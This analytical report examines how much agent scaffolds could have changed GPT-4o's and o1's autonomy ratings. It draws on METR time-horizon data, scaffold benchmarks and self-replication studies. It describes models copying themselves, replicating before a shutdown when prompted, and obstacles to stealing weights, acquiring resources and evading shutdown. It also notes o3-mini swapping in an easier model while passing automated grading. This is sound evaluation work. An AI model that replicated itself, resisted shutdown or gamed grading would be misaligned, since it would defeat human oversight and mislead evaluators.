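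The best scaffold also depended on the type of work. Triframe, the METR scaffold that chooses among six commands, had considerably improved DeepSeek-V3's results on general autonomy tasks. But AIDE did better in METR's first trials on RE-Bench, so METR used AIDE there.

Extra time was an inefficient way to make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3, which METR found roughly comparable to GPT-4o on these tasks, needed 16 hours to match o1's one-hour performance.

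### From good scripts to research

With a scaffold that kept the model working, repeated attempts helped most, doubling the MLE-bench medal rates of both GPT-4o and o1-preview. Giving GPT-4o four times as many hours raised its rate by a third, and a newer scaffold raised o1-preview's by about as much. Replacing a scaffold that let the model quit helped more than any of these changes, but OpenAI had already done that for its MLE-bench tests.

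Gains from repetition also have the least to do with sustained research. Repetition works when attempts take few resources, are independent and are easy to score, and a research project doesn't meet those conditions for long. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research includes finding the data and deciding what to measure. In their 2025 slides, they added that agents were not yet solving the hardest competitions, which require novel research.

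The MLE-bench paper proposes a rough standard: a model that can solve "a large fraction" of the benchmark can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. *Pro² Agent*'s 76% in 2026 would meet that standard. The best published single-attempt result for o1-preview is 22%, and it used a scaffold that did not exist when OpenAI rated the model.

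## Later tests of replication and resource acquisition

GPT-4o and o1 both won some Kaggle medals, but neither completed a main replication task to OpenAI's satisfaction. The 2024 cards don't show whether the harness or the models caused these failures. Later tests offer some clues, because OpenAI kept giving newer models most of the same tasks in much the same harness, and outside researchers built replication tests with their own scaffolds.

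### OpenAI's tasks after o1

In January 2025, OpenAI ran o3-mini on the terminal tasks from the o1 system card, still using a simple parser for Python calls as the harness. o3-mini had the highest success rate of any model on several subtasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet and generating text with GPT-2, but the older o1-preview still had the highest overall score. o3-mini occasionally passed automatic grading on the API proxy and Mistral tasks, but OpenAI's staff read those runs and again found major parts missing. In several of them, o3-mini had swapped Mistral 7B for an easier model, as o1 had.

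OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy because of its software repairs, even though it passed none of the main replication tasks. The zeros on those tasks therefore can't fully explain why o1 was rated Low.

Scores rose sharply in February with deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. The *Deep research System Card* describes a "significant uplift" over o1 and o3-mini on the subtasks. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 scored 40% on the agentic tasks, "38% lower than deep research". OpenAI evidently meant percentage points, as it did when comparing the same two models on SWE-bench, so deep research scored about 78%.

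| Model | Date of card | Result on the agentic tasks | Autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | no main task passed | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | no main task passed, overall score below o1-preview's | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | about 78% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 40% | Low |

OpenAI described the harness in the same words for the last three models, as a simple one written for o1, so it was not too crude for a model to do well on these tasks. It may still have suited o1 poorly, if deep research was better at producing the tool calls that the parser expected.

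Deep research did no better with web browsing, which let it look up documentation, than without it.

The 78% is also less impressive than it looks, because deep research could have scored that without ever completing a main task. In January, OpenAI calculated the overall score by averaging a model's scores on the individual tasks, most of which were probably subtasks. If there were ten tasks, a model that failed both of the main terminal tasks every time could still average 80%.

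The set of tasks also shrank. OpenAI dropped one browser task in January because of problems with execution time, and another in February. From January on, it described only the terminal environment, so it had probably also dropped the task of renting a GPU. Of the main tasks, that one was the closest to acquiring resources in the real world, and OpenAI seems to have retired it before any model passed it.

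In April, OpenAI (2025) published its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tested those models for self-improvement and no longer reported results from the replication and resource acquisition tasks.

### Refusals

A model may also fail because it declines the task, and better tools don't fix that. The clearest example is in the o3-mini card, in browser tests that OpenAI ran to assess biological risk. With Ranger's browser harness, the version of o3-mini without safety training placed an order for synthetic DNA in 92% of runs, while the released version never did. Both versions succeeded 92% of the time at finding and downloading a file in the same harness, so the released version could clearly operate the browser and most likely refused to place the order.

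GPT-4.5 shows the opposite pattern, scoring 40% on the agentic tasks after safety training and 25% before, although a model that never refuses should have an advantage. OpenAI trained its unrestricted test versions differently from its released models, so the unrestricted GPT-4.5 may have been worse at following instructions or calling tools.

For the o1 models, OpenAI charted the higher of the released and unrestricted versions' scores, which could understate the worst case. Suppose the released version refuses half of its runs and succeeds in 60% of the rest, for a score of 30%, while the unrestricted version never refuses but is less skilled and scores 40%. The chart would show 40%, but a model that was as skilled as the released version and never refused would score 60%. To measure the worst case, a tester would have to train such a model or find prompts that stop the released one from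 refusing.

Refusals probably explain little of the failure on o1's main tasks. They lowered o1-preview's scores on some subtasks, but in the runs that OpenAI's staff rejected, the models had accepted the task but didn't finish it.

### Weaker models that copied themselves

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's results came from *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai. The paper noted that OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their leading models, but reported that two weaker models, which anyone could download, had copied themselves.

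The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. In each of ten trials, each model was told to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy of both the language model and its scaffold. Qwen succeeded in nine trials and Llama in five. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen and 19% to 81% for Llama, but both are well above zero.

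The scaffold was a loop with a command line, much like OpenAI's. Pan and colleagues mainly changed how the model had to think before acting. In each round, the model explained the situation, listed what was still missing, noted what it had learned, and planned three steps ahead before choosing an action. Some runs took more than 30 rounds.

Neither model refused in any trial. Llama failed partly because it misunderstood the task. In three trials it didn't work out what replication required, and in some cases it started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's language model. GPT-4o had made a similar mistake in OpenAI's tests when it built a server with no model behind it. In another failed trial, one of the systems shut down its own language model because of a suspected conflict between programs.

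Pan and colleagues also reported successful runs in two extended scenarios. In one, the system copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed it to replicate. In the other, they instructed it to copy itself and pass the same instruction to the copy. These runs show that the systems could replicate on request, but not that they wanted to survive.

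In March 2025, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. The system now had to gain access to a target device, transfer its files there, install whatever was missing and start a working copy. The largest models had two hours per trial. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once.

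The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. No model that averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, succeeded. Reasoning, language and instruction-following scores correlated most closely with success. All 32 models used the same scaffold, so the differences between them must come from the models, and a good scaffold was evidently not enough for the weaker ones.

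Some of the other 21 models may have been capable, however, because a model with a low success rate can fail all ten trials.

### Why the Fudan results differ from OpenAI's

Pan and colleagues used different models and a different task from OpenAI's, as well as a different scaffold, so the scaffold may not explain why Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and GPT-4o in none of 100. They described their method as mainly OpenAI's with a slightly better scaffold, which encourages readers to credit the scaffold for the difference.

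The replication tests left out GPT-4o and o1 for good reason. Those models run on OpenAI's servers, so a copied scaffold would still depend on the same model as the original scaffold, and both would stop if OpenAI switched that model off. A complete copy requires the weights, which are available only for open models.

The difference in tasks probably explains more of the gap than the difference in scaffolds, because copying a working installation is easier than building one from a description. In the 2024 study, the system started in a folder that contained its own code and weights, so it could study a working copy of what it had to reproduce. Pan and colleagues observed that it usually began by exploring its own set-up. OpenAI gave o1 only written instructions for the servers it had to build.

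Pan and colleagues argued in 2025 that their task was in one respect stricter than OpenAI's, because the copy had to have all the original's abilities, including replicating again. An open-source model running on a server can't replicate by itself. This difference matters to how dangerous the result would be, but it doesn't make the task harder for a system that already has all of its own parts.

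The Fudan results still show that 2024 models generally weaker than o1 could carry out about 30 steps in a row on a computer, recover from errors and end with something that worked. GPT-4o and o1 could probably have done the same if their weights had been in a folder on a suitable machine. The zeros in OpenAI's tests therefore don't show that these two models were incapable of every form of replication.

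### What a prepared machine leaves out

To replicate outside a test, a model would have to solve several problems that the Fudan researchers had already solved for it. First, it would need its own weights, which GPT-4o or o1 would have had to copy from OpenAI's servers despite people and software meant to prevent that. Anyone can download an open model's weights, which is one reason the Fudan results matter more for open models than for OpenAI's.

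Hardware is the next obstacle. Pan and colleagues ran their main 2024 trials on an isolated machine with eight A100 chips, enough for two full copies of the system. They had first done the same on two ordinary machines with mid-range chips, using compressed versions of the models. Both times, the hardware was already there and paid for. A model on its own would have to earn or steal money, open an account with a cloud provider and pass any identity checks.

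A model that copied itself would then have to keep the copy running. A Fudan trial ended once the copy responded, and nobody was trying to find it or shut it down. In the 2025 study, Pan and colleagues made the target machine harder to use, with missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space, and reported some successes despite this. But a model that handles these technical obstacles well may still be unable to keep a cloud account that the provider wants to close.

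OpenAI's o1 tests included buying computing power, at least in the GPU task, but the Fudan tests did not. OpenAI's Low rating therefore conflicts less than it appears to with the Fudan team's claim that models had crossed a "red line". OpenAI assessed whether a model had made enough progress towards dangerous autonomy, while the Fudan team tested whether it could make a working copy of itself when it had everything it needed.

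### Replication in parts

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench on 22 April 2025. The benchmark measures these abilities separately, using 20 families of tasks with easier and harder variants. In one family, an agent must create and deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the test checks whether a copy can do the same.

The AI Security Institute tested seven leading models and found that none could yet perform every component of autonomous replication. The newest models could reliably do many of the core subtasks, and models did especially well on tasks with well-defined interfaces. With ten attempts per task, the best model had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants.

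As in OpenAI's results, models did well on parts of the task but failed to complete the whole. Because these results come from a different organisation with its own tasks, the pattern in OpenAI's cards is less likely to have been produced by one harness. But the best of seven models in April 2025 is a poor guide to GPT-4o, which was almost a year old by then.

Allowing ten attempts also raises the scores above those from a single run, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time can have a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Real replication would require several components to work in sequence, and a failed step often could not be retried without consequences.

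### Tool access and skill with tools

On web tasks, having the right tool could determine whether a model succeeded. In OpenAI's ordering task, the unrestricted o3-mini scored 0% without Ranger's browser harness and 92% with it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, placed the order in every run with the browser harness, while GPT-4o did so in 10% and o1 in none. o1 was by far the strongest reasoner of the three, so it probably failed because it worked poorly with the harness, refused the task, or both. Its zero on renting a GPU could have the same explanation, and is the weakest evidence of inability among the three main tasks.

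The terminal tasks are different because GPT-4o and o1 already had the tools they needed to run commands and read the results. They seem to have lacked skill in using those tools over a long job.

OpenAI tested this more directly in April 2025, when it ran GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini alongside o3 and o4-mini in two simulated computer networks. The agent had to break into one machine from another, a skill a model might need to steal its own weights or take over hardware. OpenAI ran each scenario three ways: with only the goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code.

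No model completed either scenario when given only the goal or when given the plan. If GPT-4o and o1 had lacked only a good plan, providing one should have been enough. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini completed the larger scenario fairly reliably, but OpenAI found that the older models struggled and didn't always read the code properly. In the smaller scenario, o1 and o3-mini could also succeed once they had the code. The older models therefore had trouble largely with carrying out the work, though these networks were harder in some ways than the replication tasks.

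OpenAI gave a similar explanation for why the newer models did better than earlier reasoning models on hacking challenges, crediting better tool use and an ability to make use of long runs. With 12 attempts per challenge, o3 solved 68% of the university-level challenges and 59% of the professional ones, compared with 25% and 16% for o1-preview in the December card. o3 also scored 44% on the test of reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes, where confusion about tools had left o3-mini at 0%.

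Better scaffolding could have supplied some of this skill in 2024. But o3 and deep research improved mainly because OpenAI trained better models, so their gains don't show how much a new scaffold would have helped o1.

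## How much scaffolds add across many models

A tester can separate the effects of training and scaffolding by adding them to the same model one at a time. METR did this in March 2024 with GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o.

### Training and scaffolding added to GPT-4

METR used 195 tasks in 12 families. Some resemble OpenAI's autonomy tasks, such as building a small web service, fixing a broken server, or keeping a program running while another program tries to shut it down. But questions, estimates and puzzles accounted for 61% of the weight, and METR didn't intend the set as a test of dangerous abilities.

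METR ran the base version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, in a simple loop with Bash and Python. The base version completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 release completed 30% in the same loop.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold in three stages. First, it switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. Second, it added tools for browsing, file editing, images and structured reasoning, and revised the prompts. Third, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model to score them and pick one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions. With all three changes, GPT-4 completed 38% of the tasks.

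The scores of 30% and 38% each had a margin of error of 6 points, so the gain was not statistically significant. If the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anything from zero to about 16 points. OpenAI's training had added about three times as much as METR's scaffolding. The gain from training was roughly as large as the gain METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

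A larger token budget would not have helped much. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per attempt, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and scores had levelled off by that point. More elaborate scaffolds didn't always help either. Two public ones, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model.

METR said its estimates could be too high because it had picked tasks near the level of its agents, which exaggerates differences between them, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also gave reasons they could be too low. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it never trained the model on human demonstrations of the work. Dangerous tasks might also be further from what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more room for easy improvements. METR expected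 "substantial headroom to remain".

### Compute-equivalent gain

A few months earlier, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had reached a more dramatic conclusion from published results. To compare improvements across benchmarks, where 5 points on one may mean much more than 5 on another, the paper expressed each improvement as the extra training computation that would have produced it.

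To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, researchers take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues' example for agents is LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5, so LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS also took more computation to run, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option, for up to 80 calls in all.

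METR's result looks much smaller on this scale. Its 8 points are worth about a doubling of computation (10^(8/25)) if GPT-4 took ten times the computation of GPT-3.5 and scored about 25 points higher on METR's tasks, and if scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation. This conversion is rough. A plausible reason for the contrast with LATS is that LATS assumes an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks didn't allow, as METR found when it looked for stronger scaffolds to test.

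Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The measure also doesn't work when a bare model can't do a task at all, as with most tasks that require a computer. They suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by adopting protections at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements that others might add later.

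### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

By 2026, companies had put far more work into scaffolds. Anthropic had tuned Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI had done the same with Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether these scaffolds gave models longer time horizons than its own general-purpose ones did. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop, and ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's scaffold that chooses among several commands.

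METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

Some failures suggested that the commercial scaffolds were designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was no user. METR thought that small changes, such as prompts against giving up early, might bring moderate gains.

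Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is Bash. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%.

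On a larger set of about 445 tasks attempted by four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Most differences between harnesses for a single model were within 5 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.0% with a Bash-only harness to 73.8% with an automatically improved one.

Liu and Han did find a few larger effects. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because of how it handled long responses. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 attempts ended that way. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A tester who had tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other.

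### Three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks

Software repair may be a poor test of scaffold effects, since a model with a terminal already has most of what it needs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) instead uses GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The experiment covered 53 questions at the easiest level and 86 at the next, with five models, three scaffolds and three attempts at each question. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data.

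The baseline is a ReAct loop. In the second scaffold, a planner breaks the question into steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt. The same model plays every role.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
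| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The table shows accuracy on the harder level, with attempts that ended in a technical error counted as wrong. One such error was especially common for the Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Without the affected attempts, the gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds grows from 14 points to 28, the largest in the study. The 28-point figure may be too high, because the error tended to occur after the program had removed old tool calls from a long transcript, and long attempts are more likely to involve hard questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

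ReAct also had different tools from the two planning scaffolds. ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Some of the gain from planning may come from the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and which one scored higher depended on the model. Compared with using a rater, writing one plan and following it lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11.

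Longer output doesn't explain the gains. On the harder level, ReAct produced the most output and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 in the scaffold with a rater and 6 in the one with a single plan. But when a tool call failed, the model reached a correct answer only 38% of the time in ReAct, compared with 57% and 51% in the planning scaffolds.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder level, however, Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did once technical errors were removed, which contradicts the prediction. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across scaffolds. Starace ran all five models with their reasoning modes off, which probably makes a separate planning step more valuable. This setup is closer to GPT-4o's case than to o1's.

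### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) records the accuracy and cost of models in different scaffolds. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses HAL's results for 18 models. For most of its benchmarks, HAL pairs a specialist scaffold, designed for that benchmark, with a generalist one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

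The specialist scaffolds usually improved accuracy, though sometimes by using many more tokens. In the most extreme cases, they reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On a scientific programming benchmark, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how well models and scaffolds predicted scores, after rescaling the scores so that gains near 0% or 100% counted for more. Price and benchmark together accounted for about 52% of the variation in the rescaled scores. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

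This doesn't mean that a better scaffold raises accuracy more than a better model does. Gundlach and colleagues measured performance for a given amount of money, and stronger models usually cost more, so their calculation credits some of the model's contribution to price. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues found that the choice of model explained more of the overall variation in performance than the agent's design, although the design still mattered.

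In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) pointed out much larger differences in accuracy on the same leaderboard. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini differed by nearly 48 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. But they limit this claim to models of similar ability, and differences between such models are small to begin with.

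### Why the findings differ

How much a scaffold adds depends largely on the baseline. Both METR and Liu and Han compared scaffolds that could already run code, show the model the result and let it try again, so there were few serious faults left to fix. HAL often compared a scaffold designed for the task with one that wasn't. Liu and Han cite an extreme case in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gain came mainly from how limited the first setup was.

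How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. Fixing a bug in a code repository takes little more than a terminal, but answering a question about a website or a spreadsheet may depend on which browser or file reader the model has. *MASEval* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's results on a set of travel tasks differed by 31 points between two agent frameworks.

Scaffolds can also affect cost without a matching change in accuracy. Liu and Han found that one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. That difference would matter much less to a tester setting a risk rating than to a company choosing software, unless the saving allowed more attempts or let the model finish work that had previously exceeded its budget.

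Extra tokens themselves help more in some fields than in others. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the Institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. It wrote that extra tokens had rarely changed results until recently, because models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

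The institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later found large gains from bigger budgets on terminal tasks and hard mathematics as well, but smaller gains on some other benchmarks. Letting a model submit again helped on every benchmark where the researchers tested it. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. More tokens can therefore help, despite METR's flat result for Opus 4.5, but the gains of 2026 models don't show that GPT-4o or o1 would have benefited from them.

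Training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah (2026) points out that developers of open models have collected their training examples of agent work almost exclusively in one scaffold, OpenHands. Liu and Han report from that work that models trained on one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without such training varied far less.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes how this can happen. During training, a model learns which actions work in its harness, and those habits may not work in another. In one experiment, a new harness let the model make several clicks at once. This slightly raised the best achievable score, but the model's own score fell because it kept its habits from the old harness. After further training, it scored higher than it had in the old harness. Switching to a better scaffold without retraining the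 model may therefore lower its score.

### What this implies for GPT-4o and o1

GPT-4o's case is most like that of the June 2023 GPT-4 in METR's first experiment. Both were OpenAI chat models trained to follow instructions and call tools, neither reasoned at length before acting, and METR's basic loop was probably similar to what OpenAI used. METR's scaffolds took about a year to develop and added 8 points. GPT-4o gained more than that on software repairs, where its score roughly doubled, and Starace's results suggest that planning can add more than 10 points to the score of a model that isn't reasoning.

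GPT-4o could therefore plausibly have gained around 10 points, or perhaps 20 with a well-chosen scaffold, on tasks it could already sometimes do. It would probably have gained less on OpenAI's harder replication tasks.

o1 is harder to place. It reasoned much better than GPT-4, but OpenAI had trained the o1 models much less for work with tools than later reasoning models. In that respect it fell somewhere between METR's base GPT-4, which scored 5%, and the trained version, which scored 30%. Most of what the base model lacked came from training, and a scaffold can only partly replace that.

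METR also didn't know which tool formats o1 was trained on. The studies of training and harnesses suggest that a mismatch between a model's trained formats and its scaffold could lower scores by tens of points, and o1's large improvement in METR's adapted scaffold fits this. The problem should have been smaller in OpenAI's own harness, but that harness relied on Python calls, as HAL's generalist scaffold does. o4-mini's 48-point difference shows how badly a capable reasoning model can do in a scaffold that doesn't suit it.

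A gain of 20 points or more on moderately difficult tasks is therefore plausible for o1, though this estimate is more uncertain than the one for GPT-4o. The small differences that METR and Liu and Han found in 2026 are a poor guide to o1 because they come mostly from models that already worked well in a simple loop. In METR's tests, o1 did not.

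## How far the two models were from a higher rating

Better scaffolds might have added 10 or 20 percentage points to GPT-4o's score on moderately difficult tasks, and perhaps more to o1's. Whether that would have changed either rating depends on how close the models were to Medium, and OpenAI never published a cut-off. We can still estimate how close they were by comparing the length of the tasks each model could handle with the kind of work Medium describes. OpenAI's later decisions also help, because it rated another model Medium only eight weeks after publishing o1's system card.

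### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model works on it.

Kwa and colleagues tested models on 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven were the RE-Bench research tasks, which counted as eight hours each. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each model attempted every task about eight times.

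Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The horizon is h, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

If a model has a horizon of 40 minutes and β is 0.86, the curve predicts that it completes 80% of 8-minute tasks, 28% of two-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. This β is realistic for the period, since Kwa and colleagues found that the task length a model completes 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

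### Nine minutes and 39 minutes

GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, with a METR confidence interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. Kwa and colleagues give 39.2 minutes for o1. METR's intervals often extend about a factor of two either way, and a similar spread for o1 would run from roughly 20 to 80 minutes. The errors are strongly correlated between models because all are tested on the same tasks, so the fourfold gap between GPT-4o and o1 is more reliable than either estimate.

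GPT-4o ran in METR's basic loop, while o1 ran in Triframe, the scaffold that chooses among six commands. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks on o1, more than on any other model except the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 39 minutes therefore already include much of what a better scaffold could add for o1, so adding the whole estimated gain would count some of it twice.

METR's earlier tests allow a rough estimate of how much Triframe lengthened o1's horizon. In those tests, an early o1 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both used the basic scaffold. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had horizons of 18 and 29 minutes in that scaffold. If the models ranked the same way on these tasks, o1's horizon without Triframe would have been below 18 or 29 minutes, depending on the version of Claude. Triframe would then have multiplied it by at least 2.2 or 1.4, respectively.

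Kwa and colleagues still regarded their results as a lower bound, and thought some models might be somewhat more capable than the results showed. A larger token budget alone probably wouldn't have helped much, since they set the limits high enough for success rates to level off. But more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost, so they could have spent more on repeated attempts or other uses of computation.

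### The distance in doublings

OpenAI's definition of Medium gives no task length, so any calculation requires assuming one. Kwa and colleagues thought that the shortest tasks that could be economically useful projects on their own take about an hour, so an hour is a reasonable minimum for OpenAI's example of a paid freelance job. A stricter reader might expect a model rated Medium to handle multi-day work, meaning at least 16 working hours.

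To reach a required task length, a model's horizon must double log₂(required length / horizon) times. For o1 and a 16-hour task, in minutes, that is log₂(960 / 39.2), or about 4.6 doublings.

| Assumed length for Medium | Doublings GPT-4o needed | Doublings o1 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 hours | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 8 hours | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 16 hours | 6.7 | 4.6 |

Even a scaffold that quadrupled a model's horizon, supplying two of these doublings, would have brought o1 only to about 2 hours 37 minutes and GPT-4o to 37 minutes, both far short of 16 hours. If an hour is enough for a higher rating, though, doubling the horizon would have been sufficient for o1, while GPT-4o would have fallen short even with a fourfold gain.

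With β at 0.86, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on tasks the model completed 50% of the time to about 64%, and quadrupling it raises the rate to about 77%. The gain of 10 to 20 percentage points that seems plausible for GPT-4o therefore corresponds to a horizon 1.6 to 2.7 times as long. A fourfold gain is a generous estimate for GPT-4o, and for o1 it would have to come in addition to any gain from Triframe.

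The estimates above use a 50% success rate, but the first route to Medium requires a model to chain actions and acquire resources "robustly". If that means an 80% success rate, o1's horizon was about 7 to 10 minutes, around three doublings short of even one-hour tasks. The first route therefore looks out of reach for both models on any of these assumptions.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR later moved its tests to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, and reran GPT-4o on the original tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, a change of 0.6 doublings, although nobody had been trying to make the model perform better or worse. METR found that GPT-4o scored significantly higher in the old system, and took this as reasonable evidence that the model was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold and prompts.

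The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR revised its task set in early 2026, its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that no one had completed, staff estimated the length, and the factor was four. For 2024 models, this noise hardly affected the 50% horizon, but it biased the 80% horizon downwards. o1's 80% horizon of 7 to 10 minutes may therefore be too low.

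How long a task takes also depends on who does it. In METR's code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the same issues. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take someone who knows the code one to three hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its human times on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, so they are not typical workers.

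A model that averages 50% success can still have very uneven results across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If o1's results were similarly uneven, extra attempts would have helped on only some of the tasks near its horizon.

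The largest problem for this comparison is that METR's tasks are tidier than the work a self-replicating model would have to do. A program scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. With each extra point, the models' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower, relative to the rate expected from task length. None of the tasks scored above 8. Keeping a rented server while its owner tries to close the account would probably score higher, so the horizons probably overstate both models' capacity for dangerous autonomy.

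### Why OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium

OpenAI did not set its ratings by time horizon, and its next decision suggests that it used a much lower bar. On 31 January 2025, it rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy because, it said, the model's SWE-bench result "demonstrates its ability to competently execute well-specified coding tasks".

| Test | o3-mini | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Interview coding, one attempt | 92% | higher than the o1 models |
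| Interview multiple choice | same as o1 | – |
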